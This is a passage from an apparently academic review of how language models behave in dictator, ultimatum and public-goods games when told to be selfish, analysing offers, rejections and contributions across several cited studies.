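The fraction of its usual giving that a model maintains when told to be selfish depends as much on its default as on its response to the selfish prompt, and defaults are unstable. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in the dictator game without telling any of them to be selfish. The study used ten neutral versions of the task, ran each ten times, and varied the system prompt, the sum and the unit. Most of the models typically split the money equally. When they didn't, they usually gave more than half, as Grok, Gemini and Llama often did. Only Qwen 2.5 7B leaned noticeably towards keeping the money.

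If most defaults are near 50 percent, a model that still gives 5 percent when told to be selfish has a surviving fraction of about 10 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B, which gives 22.1 percent, has one of about 44 percent. But some defaults shifted with details that shouldn't matter. Gemini gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people tend to become less generous. Long system prompts from the commercial DeepSeek and Grok chatbots raised giving in several other companies' models, while a prompt from Claude had little effect. A surviving fraction calculated from one neutral prompt could therefore change considerably with another.

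Llama 3 70B had opposite defaults in two of these experiments. Horton and colleagues found it fairly selfish when they assigned no preference, while Einwiller and colleagues found that it mostly split the money equally and often gave away more than half. The difference is probably due to the choices available. Einwiller and colleagues let the model name any division, including an equal one. Horton and colleagues offered two divisions, and in the earlier example, where the dictator takes either 600 or 300 out of 1,000, neither was equal.

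Choices in that game don't reveal whether a player prefers equality. A player with the inequity-averse preferences described earlier and a weight *b* of 0.6 on being ahead would split the money equally in an ordinary dictator game. Here, keeping 600 and leaving 400 puts this player 200 ahead, for a utility of 600 − 0.6 × 200 = 480. Taking 300 and leaving 700 yields at most 300, and less if the player minds being behind. This player therefore makes the same choice as a payoff maximiser. Both options add up to 1,000, so caring about the total gives no reason to prefer either. Only someone who valued the other player's money above their own would leave the 700.

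Other choices in the Charness and Rabin series are better tests of selfishness. Phelps and Russell describe one in which the dictator can take 600 and leave 300, or take 500 and leave 700. A dictator who chooses the second option gives up 100 so that the other player gets 400 more, which raises the total from 900 to 1,200 and narrows the difference between the players from 300 to 200. A model that takes the 600 is turning down that chance to help. Horton and colleagues report near-perfect compliance, which is convincing because it holds across their games and because the same models usually switched to the option with the largest total when told to care only about the total.

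### Why Llama kept giving when others stopped

Wording probably explains part of the gap. Models give less as the instructions become more explicit. They give 22.1 percent when the prompt uses a single adjective, 5 percent when it assigns a selfish role and a money goal, and almost nothing when it makes their own payoff their only concern.

The control group in Phelps and Russell's experiment fits this pattern. It had one mild selfish cue, the goal in the rules, and gave 18 percent, close to Llama's 22.1 percent with one adjective. Adding a selfish role to the goal lowered the figure to 5 percent. The drop from 18 to 5 percent is better evidence for the effect of wording than any comparison between experiments, because the models and options stayed the same. The similarity between 18 and 22.1 percent could easily be a coincidence, since GPT-3.5 and Llama may give very different amounts by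 default.

The choices a game allows also affect how much a model appears to share. A model that tends to give $10 out of $100 could do so in Zhang and colleagues' game. With Phelps and Russell's five options, it would have to give either nothing or 25 percent, and if it usually gave nothing, it would look perfectly selfish. In a game with two options, a slight tendency to give may never change the choice.

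The way the average is calculated can make a large difference too. In Zhang and colleagues' probability-weighted average, a gift with a 40 percent chance counts for 40 percent. Phelps and Russell sampled answers at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.6, which favour the likeliest answer. To see how much this could matter, imagine a model with a 60 percent chance of giving nothing and a 40 percent chance of giving half:

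| Method | Chance of an equal split | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 40% | 20% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.6 | 34% | 17% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.1 | 2% | 1% |

Changing only the temperature moves the imaginary model's average gift between 1 and 20 percent. Temperature may have affected the real results less than this example suggests. Phelps and Russell found no significant difference between their two temperatures, which implies that few of GPT-3.5's decisions were as finely balanced as the one in the example. Horton and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and their models still followed their instructions.

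The remaining possible explanation is a difference between the models themselves. Llama 3.1 8B's giving may be due to its small size. Model family alone doesn't explain it, because the much larger Llama 3 70B, released by the same company in the same year, followed the instruction to care only about its own payoff. GPT-3.5 also became more responsive to the selfish role between versions. In the March and June releases, the odds of a larger gift were about 13 times as high in the control group as in the selfish group, and in the November release about 26 times as high. This change, along with the older GPT-3 models' failure to follow their assigned preferences, suggests that more capable models act on selfish instructions more reliably. The evidence is thin, because the wording and the set of options changed along with the models.

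Ma's experiment gives a more specific reason to think that the model's size may matter. He checked whether each model had worked out both players' payoffs correctly. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each did so in 96 percent of their usable answers, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 40 percent. Ma's game was more complicated than the one Zhang and colleagues used, since both players began with money and the dictator could sometimes take as well as give. Still, a model that often gets the payoffs wrong may also fail to connect "selfish" with giving nothing. Some of the 22.1 percent could therefore be due to a small model misunderstanding the task, and a larger or newer model might give considerably less in response to the same word.

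## The ultimatum game: offers and rejections by models told to be selfish

In the ultimatum game, unlike the dictator game, a selfish proposer may offer a large share to avoid rejection. Only the amount above what a selfish proposer would offer therefore shows generosity.

### How much of an offer is generous

Suppose a proposer has $100 and can offer $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50. The acceptance rates below are invented, but they rise with the offer, as they do among people. The last column shows what the proposer would earn from a responder who accepts every offer.

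| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Expected payoff | Payoff if the responder accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 25% | $22.50 | $90 |
| $20 | 50% | $40.00 | $80 |
| $30 | 75% | $52.50 | $70 |
| $40 | 95% | $57.00 | $60 |
| $50 | 100% | $50.00 | $50 |

The expected payoff is the chance of acceptance multiplied by what the proposer keeps, so offering $30 is worth 0.75 × $70 = $52.50. At these rates the most profitable offer is $40, almost exactly the human average. A proposer who offers $50 gives up $7 of expected payoff, and only the $10 above the best selfish offer counts as generous. In general, if *q*(*x*) is the chance that the responder accepts *x* out of a sum *w*, the best selfish offer *x*\* is the one that maximises

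*q*(*x*) × (*w* − *x*),

and the generous part of an actual offer is *x* − *x*\*.

If the responder accepts everything, the best offer in the table is $10, so an offer of $40 gives away $30 more than necessary. The same $40 offer can therefore be very generous or not generous at all, depending on what the proposer expects the responder to accept. A selfish proposer may also offer more out of caution, preferring a certain $50 to a 95 percent chance of $60.

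Most experiments with models don't record what the proposer expected, but generosity and self-interest can each explain only so much of an offer. Generosity can account for at most the amount above the smallest offer allowed. Self-interest can hardly explain an offer above one half. If the proposer expects an equal split to be accepted, offering more gives up money without reducing the risk of rejection, however much the proposer dislikes risk.

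### What models offer without a selfish instruction

Some models offer more than half. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in a single-round game. A typical prompt told the model that it had $10 to split with another AI model and that neither would get anything if the other declined, then asked how much it proposed and why. This neutral prompt didn't tell the model to earn as much as possible or give it any other objective, so the results show how models behave by default rather than how well they follow a selfish instruction.

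Araujo and Uhlig varied the sum from $10 to $10,000. In some games the model played for itself, and in others it advised a human proposer. The responder was either a person or another model. In separate runs, they asked each model for the lowest share it would accept, or that the person it advised should accept. The table's last two columns cover only the games in which the model proposed for itself, and the other columns average over all these versions.

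| Model | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable offer | Difference | Payoff forgone against a model | Payoff forgone against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 7.3 | 7.6% | 60.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 11.4 | 64.7% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 16.6 | 27.7% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 34.1 | 96.3% | 96.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 15.6 | 11.0% | 64.7% |
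| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 31.6 | 47.2% | 76.7% |

If a model predicts that responders will behave as it would, the difference between its offer and its own minimum roughly measures how much of the offer is generosity. By that standard, Llama 3.3 70B is the most generous of the six, though its average offer looks ordinary. Mistral offers much more, but its own minimum as a responder is nearly half, so a large part of its offer could come from predicting that others have a similarly high minimum.

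Llama 3.3's average combines very different offers. When it played for itself with $10, it offered about 92 percent, but when it advised a human proposer, it suggested about 20 percent. The responders were the same in both cases, so the risk of rejection can't explain the 72-point difference. The model is apparently much more willing to give away its own money than a user's.

The models mostly said they made their offers to avoid rejection. In one answer, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI responder, to be sure of getting something. That is poor strategy, since an equal split would be nearly as safe and earn five times as much. Araujo and Uhlig caution that such explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. They suspect that the very high offers come from training on human feedback, which rewards models for answers that people rate highly, but they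 didn't test models without that training.

Four of the six models made offers closer to the self-interest prediction when the stakes were higher. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the share offered by about 5 percentage points in DeepSeek and Mistral, 9 in Llama 3.3 and 13 in Llama 3.2. People also offer modestly smaller shares when more money is at stake. GPT-5 mini offered about the same share at every stake, and Gemma offered a larger share as the stakes rose.

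The forgone payoff in the last two columns is high both for generous offers and for offers too low to be accepted, so it doesn't measure generosity. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a human responder would accept 25 percent or more, and that a model responder would accept its own average minimum or more. They then compared what the proposer would earn with the most it could have earned. Against a person, a proposer with $100 can earn at most $75. An offer of $60 leaves $40, so the proposer forgoes $35 of the possible $75, or 47 percent. An offer of $20 counts as rejected, so the proposer forgoes 100 percent.

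This explains why GPT-5 mini, the least generous model, appears to give up 60 percent of its possible payoff against people. At $10 it offered them about 18 percent on average, which is below the assumed threshold. When it advised a person playing against a model, it offered about 1 percent and lost 96 percent of the possible payoff. An accepted offer that small would have given up almost nothing, so almost all of its offers must have fallen below its own average minimum, which was also about 1 percent. A large forgone payoff is a sign of generosity only when the offers were high, as with Llama 3.2, Mistral and many of the offers Llama 3.3 made on its own behalf.

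GPT-5 mini already plays close to the self-interest prediction, so telling it to be selfish could hardly lower its offers further. Llama 3.2 and Mistral offer much more, so their offers could fall a lot.

### What models offer when told to be selfish

The earliest experiment, in Guo's *GPT Agents in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), is now mainly of historical interest. Guo had GPT-3.5 agents play five rounds with the same partner, dividing $100 in each. In the selfish condition, Guo asked them to pretend to be a human with two features, payoff maximisation and strategic thinking. The comparison condition added a third feature, social preferences. Before every round, Guo reminded the agents that the goal was to maximise the total payoff.

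The payoff maximisers offered $32.00 on average, and agents with social preferences offered $34.49. If the smallest possible offer is $1, the selfish agents exceeded it by 31 points, for a human ratio of 31/39.4, or 0.79. This is an upper bound on their generosity, and the real amount is probably much lower. Responders rejected 43 percent of offers in the selfish condition, so proposers had good reason to offer more to avoid rejection. The request to pretend to be human may also have raised offers, since Polachek and colleagues found that asking models for "human-like" decisions generally raises offers in the ultimatum game.

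*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that varied selfishness in steps. It used five descriptions of a person, based on the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of how far people pursue their own interests at others' expense. At level 1, the person puts fairness and cooperation before personal gain. At level 3, they balance their own interests with those of others. At level 5, they ruthlessly pursue their own interests, are willing to harm others and may even enjoy seeing them suffer. Seventeen open models, with 1 to 20 billion parameters, played a single-round game for €40. The proposer could either split the money equally or keep €32 and offer €8. The responder could accept or reject the €8.

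| Description in the prompt | Proposers who offered an equal split | Responders who accepted €8 of €40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | about 70% | about 82% |
| Level 1, least selfish | 91% | 69% |
| Level 2 | 77% | about 78% |
| Level 3 | 42% | 92% |
| Level 4 | 18% | 86% |
| Level 5, most selfish | 17% | 75% |

The three figures marked "about" are calculated from averages, because Ferraz and colleagues don't report the figures themselves. The level 2 figure comes from the average over all five levels. The neutral figures come from comparing the published averages with those in the working paper, *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (2025), whose averages included the answers to the neutral prompt.

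The self-interest prediction in this game is the smallest available offer, 20 percent of the money. At level 5, models offered an equal split 17 percent of the time and the minimum otherwise, so their average offer was about 25 percent, 5 points above the prediction. They chose the equal split 24 percent as often as under the neutral prompt (the surviving fraction). People in the study that Ferraz and colleagues used as a benchmark chose it 81 percent of the time, so the human ratio is 17/81, or 0.21.

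Some of these equal splits could still be strategic. A guaranteed €20 is worth more than a risky €32 if the probability of acceptance is below 62.5 percent (20/32). The models in the responder role accepted about 80 percent of the time, which would make the selfish offer worth about €25.60. A proposer therefore had a selfish reason to split equally only if it expected an acceptance rate below 62.5 percent.

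The 17 percent also isn't typical of the individual models. At the two highest levels, 12 of the 17 models made the selfish offer more than 99 percent of the time. According to the working paper, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, Dolphin 3 and Llama 3.2 still preferred the equal split at level 5. The DeepSeek model chose the equal split in 94 percent of its answers across all levels, so the description hardly affected it. The prompt listed the equal split as option A, and a weak model that tends to pick the first option would look fair however selfish the description was.

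Ferraz and colleagues also ran a smaller test with two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Both always split equally at levels 1 and 2 and never did at levels 3, 4 and 5. Neither showed any residual generosity in this game, but it offered only two options, so a slight tendency to give might not have shown up.

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told the model that it was greedy, defined a greedy person as someone who is selfish and cares only about themselves, and gave it the goal of maximising its share of the money. The players had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide a single sum of $10. The proposer made a new offer after each rejection, and both players got nothing if the fifth offer was rejected. Neither player could see the other's persona. Some prompts asked the model to reason about a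 player's beliefs, desires and intentions (theory of mind) before each decision.

Karthik Sreedhar and Lydia Chilton used greedy and fair personas in the ultimatum game, with rules for what each type should do. Yadav and colleagues later took a similar approach and expected a greedy proposer to keep at least 70 percent in the opening offer. Six older models, among them GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, described their opening offers under the greedy persona as greedy or very greedy in 896 of 899 games. On average, these proposers ended up with only 60 to 64 percent of the money. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training models to cooperate keeps them from acting as selfishly as the persona requires.

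The final division is a poor test of that suggestion because it reflects the concessions that proposers made after rejections. The opening offer is a better test. An October 2026 revision of the study reports 240 games with four newer models as greedy proposers. These were three large models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. In every opening offer, the proposer kept at least $7. Yet the three large models finished with between 47 and 51 percent of the money when they faced fair or greedy responders.

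Yadav and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.8 as proposing equal splits in these games, but their scores show that it did so only after a series of rejections. Its games with fair and greedy responders lasted almost exactly five rounds on average, and the rejected offers averaged about $2.50. Offers of $1, $2, $3, $4 and finally $5 would produce these averages, though other sequences would too. When the responder had a selfless persona and accepted immediately, Claude kept between 89 and 90 percent. It couldn't have known which persona it was facing, so it probably opened at about $1 with every responder.

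An opening of $1 out of $10 matches the self-interest prediction for whole-dollar offers. Raising the offer after four rejections also makes sense for a selfish player, because low offers have failed and only one chance remains to earn anything. So Claude's equal splits with greedy responders show little or no generosity. The earlier models' 60 to 64 percent may have a similar explanation, but their averages combine many prompts and partners, so it is harder to tell.

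The persona mattered more than the stated goal. As a proposer with a selfless persona and the goal of maximising its own share, Claude Opus 4.8 still offered all $10 to fair and greedy responders when the prompt asked for no extra reasoning. In the dictator game, GPT-3.5 likewise followed its altruistic roles over its money goal.

The more capable models follow the instruction to be selfish almost fully when they are proposers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 never chose the generous option at the higher levels of selfishness, and the newer models in Yadav and colleagues' study opened with at most $3. Generosity persists most clearly in a few small open models, and the instruction may have no effect on some of them.

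### How often selfish responders reject

A responder told to be selfish should never reject a positive offer in a single-round game. Some models behave this way without being told to be selfish. GPT-5 mini's minimum acceptable offer averaged 0.2 percent under Araujo and Uhlig's neutral prompt, almost exactly as predicted. Mistral's minimum was 46.7 percent, more than twice what the Santa Clara students asked for even before their lesson in self-interest.

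Some of these minimums changed drastically depending on who the responder was. Llama 3.2 demanded at least half in most versions of the game, but accepted small amounts when it played for itself against another model. Rejection rates measured against one kind of opponent may therefore not hold against another.

The next table shows rejections that cost the responder money under a selfish prompt. In Yadav and colleagues' games, rejecting an early offer leaves the money available for later rounds, so the table counts only games that ended without an agreement.

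| Responder | Selfish text | Costly rejections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (Guo) | Payoff maximisation and strategic thinking | 43% of offers, which averaged 32% of the sum |
| 17 open models (Ferraz and colleagues) | Level 5 personality | 25% of offers of 20% |
| GPT-5.1 (Ferraz and colleagues) | Level 5 personality | None |
| Six older models (Yadav and colleagues) | Greedy persona, greedy proposer | About 6% of 300 games |
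| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 (Yadav and colleagues) | Greedy persona, greedy proposer | None in 60 games |
| GPT-5.4 nano (Yadav and colleagues) | Greedy persona, greedy proposer | 4 of 20 games |

People reject about 16 percent of the offers they receive, which average 40 percent of the sum. Models that faced smaller offers would have rejected more often even if they behaved exactly like people, so the open models' 25 percent rejection rate doesn't show that they are harsher.

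The averages again combine models that behave very differently. Five of Ferraz and colleagues' 17 models accepted the €8 every time at every level of selfishness, as GPT-5.1 did. At the other extreme, an uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted it only 20 percent of the time overall. The model explained 42 percent of the variation in responders' decisions, and the personality level explained 4 percent. For proposers, the model explained 23 percent and the personality level 37 percent. A selfish description therefore changes offers much more reliably than it changes rejections.

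Ferraz and colleagues also compare their models with selfish people, but they contradict themselves about how selfish people respond. In their introduction, they describe people with high scores as more willing to accept the 80:20 split, but in their analysis they report that acceptance fell steeply as scores rose. Until someone resolves the contradiction, we can't tell from the comparison whether a selfish model's rejections resemble a selfish person's.

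### What a rejection by a selfish model means

Rejecting €8 out of €40 costs the responder €8 and the proposer €32, so it breaks a selfish instruction without counting as residual generosity.

A model that rejects an offer of a fifth of the sum behaves as if *a*, the weight the inequity-aversion formula gives to getting less than the other player, were above one third. The formula can't show whether such a model is fair-minded, spiteful or acting out a character.

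On Ferraz and colleagues' selfishness scale, models rejected 31 percent of offers at level 1, where the description emphasises fairness, 8 percent at level 3, and 25 percent at level 5, where the description is more ruthless. Concern for fairness may explain the fall between levels 1 and 3, since it should produce fewer rejections as the person described becomes more selfish. For the same reason, it is unlikely to explain the rise at level 5. The word "fairness" also appeared in 89 percent of the models' justifications at level 1 but only 9 percent at level 5.

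Guo's results are also evidence against fairness as GPT-3.5's main reason for rejecting offers. If fairness had been the main reason, removing social preferences from the prompt should have lowered the rejection rate. Instead, the rate rose from 31 to 43 percent, though offers also fell by $2.49.

Spite explains rejections in the upper half of the scale better. Someone who enjoys other people's suffering might give up €8 to make a greedy proposer lose €32, and the level 5 description invites the model to play that kind of person. The clearest case is Qwen 2.5, which at level 4 mostly proposed the 80:20 split but mostly rejected it as a responder. This behaviour fits neither a fair-minded player, who wouldn't propose the split, nor a payoff maximiser, who wouldn't reject it.

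In a second test, Ferraz and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to spell out what each type of person would do. The new level 5 responder cared only about its own outcome and saw no value in costly punishment, while the level 1 responder felt compelled to punish unfairness. Across the five models they tested, the correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 with the original descriptions to +0.46 with the new ones. The new text nearly tells the model which answer to give, since it states that €8 is better than nothing. Still, the reversal suggests that many of the earlier rejections came from the kind of selfishness the original prompt described, and that the models would accept the money once the character clearly wanted it.

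Ferraz and colleagues also suggest that rejections rise at levels 4 and 5 because safety training makes models resist extremely selfish roles. The proposers' behaviour makes this less likely. At the same levels, models made the selfish offer more than 80 percent of the time, so most of them did not generally resist playing a ruthless person. A model trained to avoid greed would also be unlikely to reject money as a responder while taking €32 as a proposer.

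Some models may reject low offers because selfish people in books and business advice haggle. In one of Yadav and colleagues' transcripts, Llama 3.3 70B, playing a greedy responder, rejected an opening offer of $2, reasoning that the proposer was starting with a high demand and would probably lower it later. Rejecting early makes sense in a five-round game because it costs nothing if the proposer repeats or improves the offer. Responders facing Claude doubled their share by holding out. They rejected offers averaging about $2.50, then accepted $5 in the last round, when a rejection would have cost them that money.

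These responders could be fully following the instruction to be selfish when they reject early offers, because doing so maximises their payoff if the proposer actually raises its offers later. Backward induction gives them no reason to expect higher offers, since a selfish responder would accept $1 in the fifth round and a selfish proposer would therefore wait until then. But that reasoning assumes each player is sure the other is selfish.

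In Guo's experiment every round had its own $100, so a responder who rejected an offer lost that amount. Among the payoff maximisers, the next offer fell by $4.34 after an acceptance but by only $0.35 after a rejection, a difference of about $4. Even if that difference lasted for all four remaining rounds and the responder accepted every later offer, a first-round rejection would gain only $16, so it could pay off only if the rejected offer was below $16, half the average. Later rejections had fewer rounds in which to make up the loss. Most rejections therefore probably lost money, even if GPT-3.5 used them to bargain. The true effect of a rejection on the next offer may be smaller than $4, because responders tended to reject low offers, and a proposer whose offers vary at random will usually follow a very low offer with a higher one.

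Models could also act as if a single-round game would continue. In Araujo and Uhlig's one-round game, some explanations recommended tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. A responder that expected another round might reject €8 to push the proposer to offer more next time. Ferraz and colleagues rewrote their prompts to say that this was the responder's only opportunity to punish greedy behaviour, which should have corrected any such belief. But they also changed the personality descriptions, so the results can't show how many of the original rejections depended on expecting another round.

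## The public-goods game: contributions by models told to maximise their own payoff

Recent models told to maximise their own payoff contribute nothing in a one-round public-goods game. When the game runs for many rounds, some models contribute, especially early on. This may be generosity, but it may also be an investment, since contributing now may encourage others to contribute later. The round in which a model contributes therefore matters as much as the amount.

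### What a contribution costs

Long and Teplica had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B play games of 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 10 points and could contribute any whole number of them to a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. After each round, the models learned the total contribution and their own earnings. Besides the selfish instruction, the experimenters used a neutral prompt and a "collective" prompt that put the common good first.

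In most of the games, two different models played each other. GPT-4o always faced Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 always faced Qwen3. In a further set of games, four copies of the same model played together. The multiplier stayed at 1.6, so the marginal per-capita return was 0.8 with two players and 0.4 with four. One round could end as follows:

| Choices in one round | Two players | Four players |
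|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes 10 | 16 each | 16 each |
| One player keeps everything, the rest contribute 10 | 18 for the one who keeps, 8 for the other | 22 for the one who keeps, 12 for each of the others |
| No one contributes | 10 each | 10 each |

Whatever the others do, a player earns more by keeping all 10 points than by contributing them, so contributing is a dominated choice. The difference is 2 points in the two-player game and 6 points in the four-player game. In the two-player game, contributing 5 points leaves a player 1 point poorer and the other player 4 points richer. In the dictator game, a player has to give up 4 points to make the other player 4 points richer.

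Contributing half the endowment is therefore a much smaller sacrifice than giving half away. The human first-round average of 49 percent comes from games with many different returns, so it is probably too low a benchmark for a game with a return of 0.8.

### When contributing is selfish

Suppose that the other player in the two-player game contributes 10 points in the first round and from then on copies whatever its opponent did in the round before. Three simple plans would earn the following totals:

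| Plan | Points after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Contribute 10 in every round | 320 |
| Contribute 10 for 19 rounds and keep everything in the last | 322 |
| Never contribute | 208 |

Against this opponent, a payoff maximiser contributes everything for 19 rounds. It behaves differently from an unconditionally generous player only in the last round, and gains just 2 points by doing so.

Contributing can still raise a player's own payoff if the other player copies imperfectly. A player loses 0.2 points for each point contributed, and recovers that loss if the other player contributes an extra quarter of a point later as a result (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). With four players and a return of 0.4, each of the other three would have to add half a point. Backward induction doesn't rule out such contributions here, because Long and Teplica tell a model what to maximise but not what its opponent's goal is.

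Contributions in the last round, or in a one-round game, can't encourage other players to contribute later. They are therefore the best place to look for generosity that remains despite the instruction to be selfish, although a model may also contribute there because it got the payoffs or the round number wrong.

### Models that think they are playing themselves

Long and Teplica mainly wanted to know whether a model plays differently against itself. Some prompts described the opponent as "another AI agent", while others named the model itself, so GPT-4o was told it would play against GPT-4o. In the two-player games this was untrue. They ran 100 games for each combination of prompts and each description of the opponent, then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts. The table shows how much naming the model as its own opponent changed its average contribution, in points out of 10. A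 positive number means that the model contributed more when told it faced itself.

| Model | Both players selfish, original prompts | Both players neutral, original prompts | Both players selfish, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.0 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | +2.6 | +0.1 | −0.6 |

No model can contribute less than zero against "another AI agent", so the first column implies that GPT-4o contributed at least 3.0 points on average when the prompt named GPT-4o as the opponent. The corresponding minimums are 3.3 points for Claude, 2.0 for Llama 4 and 2.6 for Qwen3. For every model except Llama 4, there was already a gap of 2 to 3 points between the two prompts in the first round, before the players had seen each other's choices.

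This suggests that a selfish instruction leaves some tendency to contribute, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears because a player who contributes 3.3 points a round gives up only about 0.7 points. Long and Teplica also report the selfish prompt for a named opponent inconsistently. The version in the main text includes a sentence telling the model to prioritise its own payoff. The full version in the appendix omits that sentence, although the selfish prompt for an unnamed opponent includes it.

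If the models received the appendix version, the supposedly selfish pairs that faced "themselves" were actually playing under a neutral prompt. The first column would then combine the effect of the name with the effect of removing the selfish instruction. The neutral pairs show the effect of the name alone. Subtracting it leaves 2.5 points for GPT-4o, 2.8 for Claude, 1.8 for Llama 4 and 2.5 for Qwen3, which would be how much the selfish instruction lowered contributions. In that case, the floors would not measure residual generosity.

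The results with the reworded prompts fit this explanation. Both versions of the new selfish prompt contain the instruction to maximise the model's own points, and the large gaps disappeared. GPT-4o's remaining difference wasn't statistically significant. For Llama 4 and Qwen3 the effect changed direction, apparently because Llama 4 began contributing less around round five when it was supposedly playing against itself, and Qwen3 matched the reduction.

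But Long and Teplica changed more than the wording. In the original games, but not the reworded ones, they repeated the rules and the opponent's name before every round and asked for the model's reasoning before its choice. The repetition may have affected play, since Claude sometimes commented on it and in one game noted that this was the seventh reminder. A missing sentence also can't explain all of the name's effects. When both players had the collective prompt, which is complete in both versions, they contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less against "themselves" in the original games. Long and Teplica's published code could show which selfish prompt the models received.

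The games with four copies are more reliable on this point, because both versions of the prompt include the selfish instruction and the models were actually playing themselves. Each set had 50 games. The name did not significantly change the contributions of selfish copies of GPT-4o or Claude. Selfish copies of Llama 4 contributed similar amounts under both descriptions for the first five rounds, then cut their contributions earlier if they had been told they were playing themselves. Selfish copies of Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more when told this.

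Qwen3 must therefore have contributed an average of at least 2.5 points in at least one round, despite being told to maximise its own points. With a return of 0.4, a player who contributes 2.5 points loses 1.5 points overall, and each of the other three players gains 1 point. This clearly departs from the self-interest prediction for a single round, but it needn't be generous.

A selfish player can have a reason to contribute when it faces copies of itself. If all the players reason identically, they will probably make the same choice, and when everyone contributes *c* points, each earns

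10 − *c* + 1.6*c* = 10 + 0.6*c*.

A model that assumes its copies will do whatever it does should contribute all 10 points, even in the last round. Even if it is less certain, contributing looks worthwhile if it expects each point it contributes to go together with more than a quarter of a point from the other player, or more than half a point from each of three others. These thresholds are the same as for bait, but here the extra contributions come in the same round. Standard game theory rejects this argument because one player's choice doesn't cause another's, and each player would still earn more by keeping everything, so the self-interest prediction remains zero. A model that contributes for this reason departs from the prediction even though it is trying to follow its instruction.

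Some evidence suggests that models do reason this way. In Long and Teplica's games, models seldom discussed playing themselves, but they occasionally remarked that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* covers more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and finds that they cooperate as much with a stranger whose choices are correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves. Similarity seems to matter because it helps the model predict the other player, and the name seems to add little. However, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that models differ drastically in how they respond to signals that another agent resembles them.

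### From the first round to the last

In the games with reworded prompts, GPT-4o's contributions held steady or rose when it had a neutral or collective prompt, regardless of how Claude played. In the other games between these two models, including those in which both had selfish prompts, contributions declined over the rounds. The selfish pairs must therefore have contributed something at first, then less as fewer rounds remained in which a contribution could bring a return.

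Llama 4 is the clearest case of strategic contributions. In the original games, its contributions often fell sharply towards the end, whatever its prompt, and in the reworded games it always held back in the last round. A generous player would have no reason to stop then, but a payoff maximiser would, because there are no later rounds in which its partner could reciprocate. The drop also occurred under the neutral and collective prompts, which suggests that Llama 4 uses this strategy even when it isn't told to be selfish.

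Qwen3 also took advantage of the last round in the original games, but not in the reworded ones. The difference is more likely to come from the format than from greater generosity, since the reworded selfish prompt was at least as direct. The original games asked for reasoning before each choice and restated the rules, while the reworded ones asked only for a number. The reworded prompt described a summary after each round with the total contributions and the player's points, but didn't mention a round number. A model may therefore have had to count 19 earlier rounds to know that it was in the last one, and could have contributed in round 20 because it hadn't counted them.

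*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) shows that some models keep contributing even when they don't have to count. Teo ran ten-round games with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, using versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. He compared the models with 96 people who had played the same game in St. Gallen. The people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, or about 4.6 percent of the endowment, nearly twice the average decline in Burton-Chellew and West's collection of experiments. The models' contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on model size.

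Teo then stated explicitly which round was the last. The 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount at four of the five temperatures he tried. But it contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one. Teo concludes that the models associate a style of play with a kind of game and don't work backwards from the last round.

None of Teo's prompts told a model to maximise its own payoff, so his results don't measure residual generosity, but they do show that the last-round test works only for models that can use the knowledge of which round is last. A payoff maximiser that doesn't think ahead may keep contributing in the last round out of habit, which would look like generosity. Teo notes that in a larger benchmark by Affonso, more capable models do stop contributing in the last round. Teo's closest equivalent to a selfish instruction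 was a competitive description of the game, which lowered first-round contributions in the larger models but raised them in the smaller ones. This is another reason to be cautious about reading generosity into the choices of small models.

People's contributions also decline over the rounds, but the cause may be different from that in selfish models. The human decline is gradual and, if Burton-Chellew and West are right, comes largely from learning. A sudden drop at the end, like Llama 4's, suggests planning instead. A gradual decline between two selfish models is harder to interpret, because each model sees the other's contributions and may only be matching a partner that gives a little less each time.

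### A selfish character with a selfish goal

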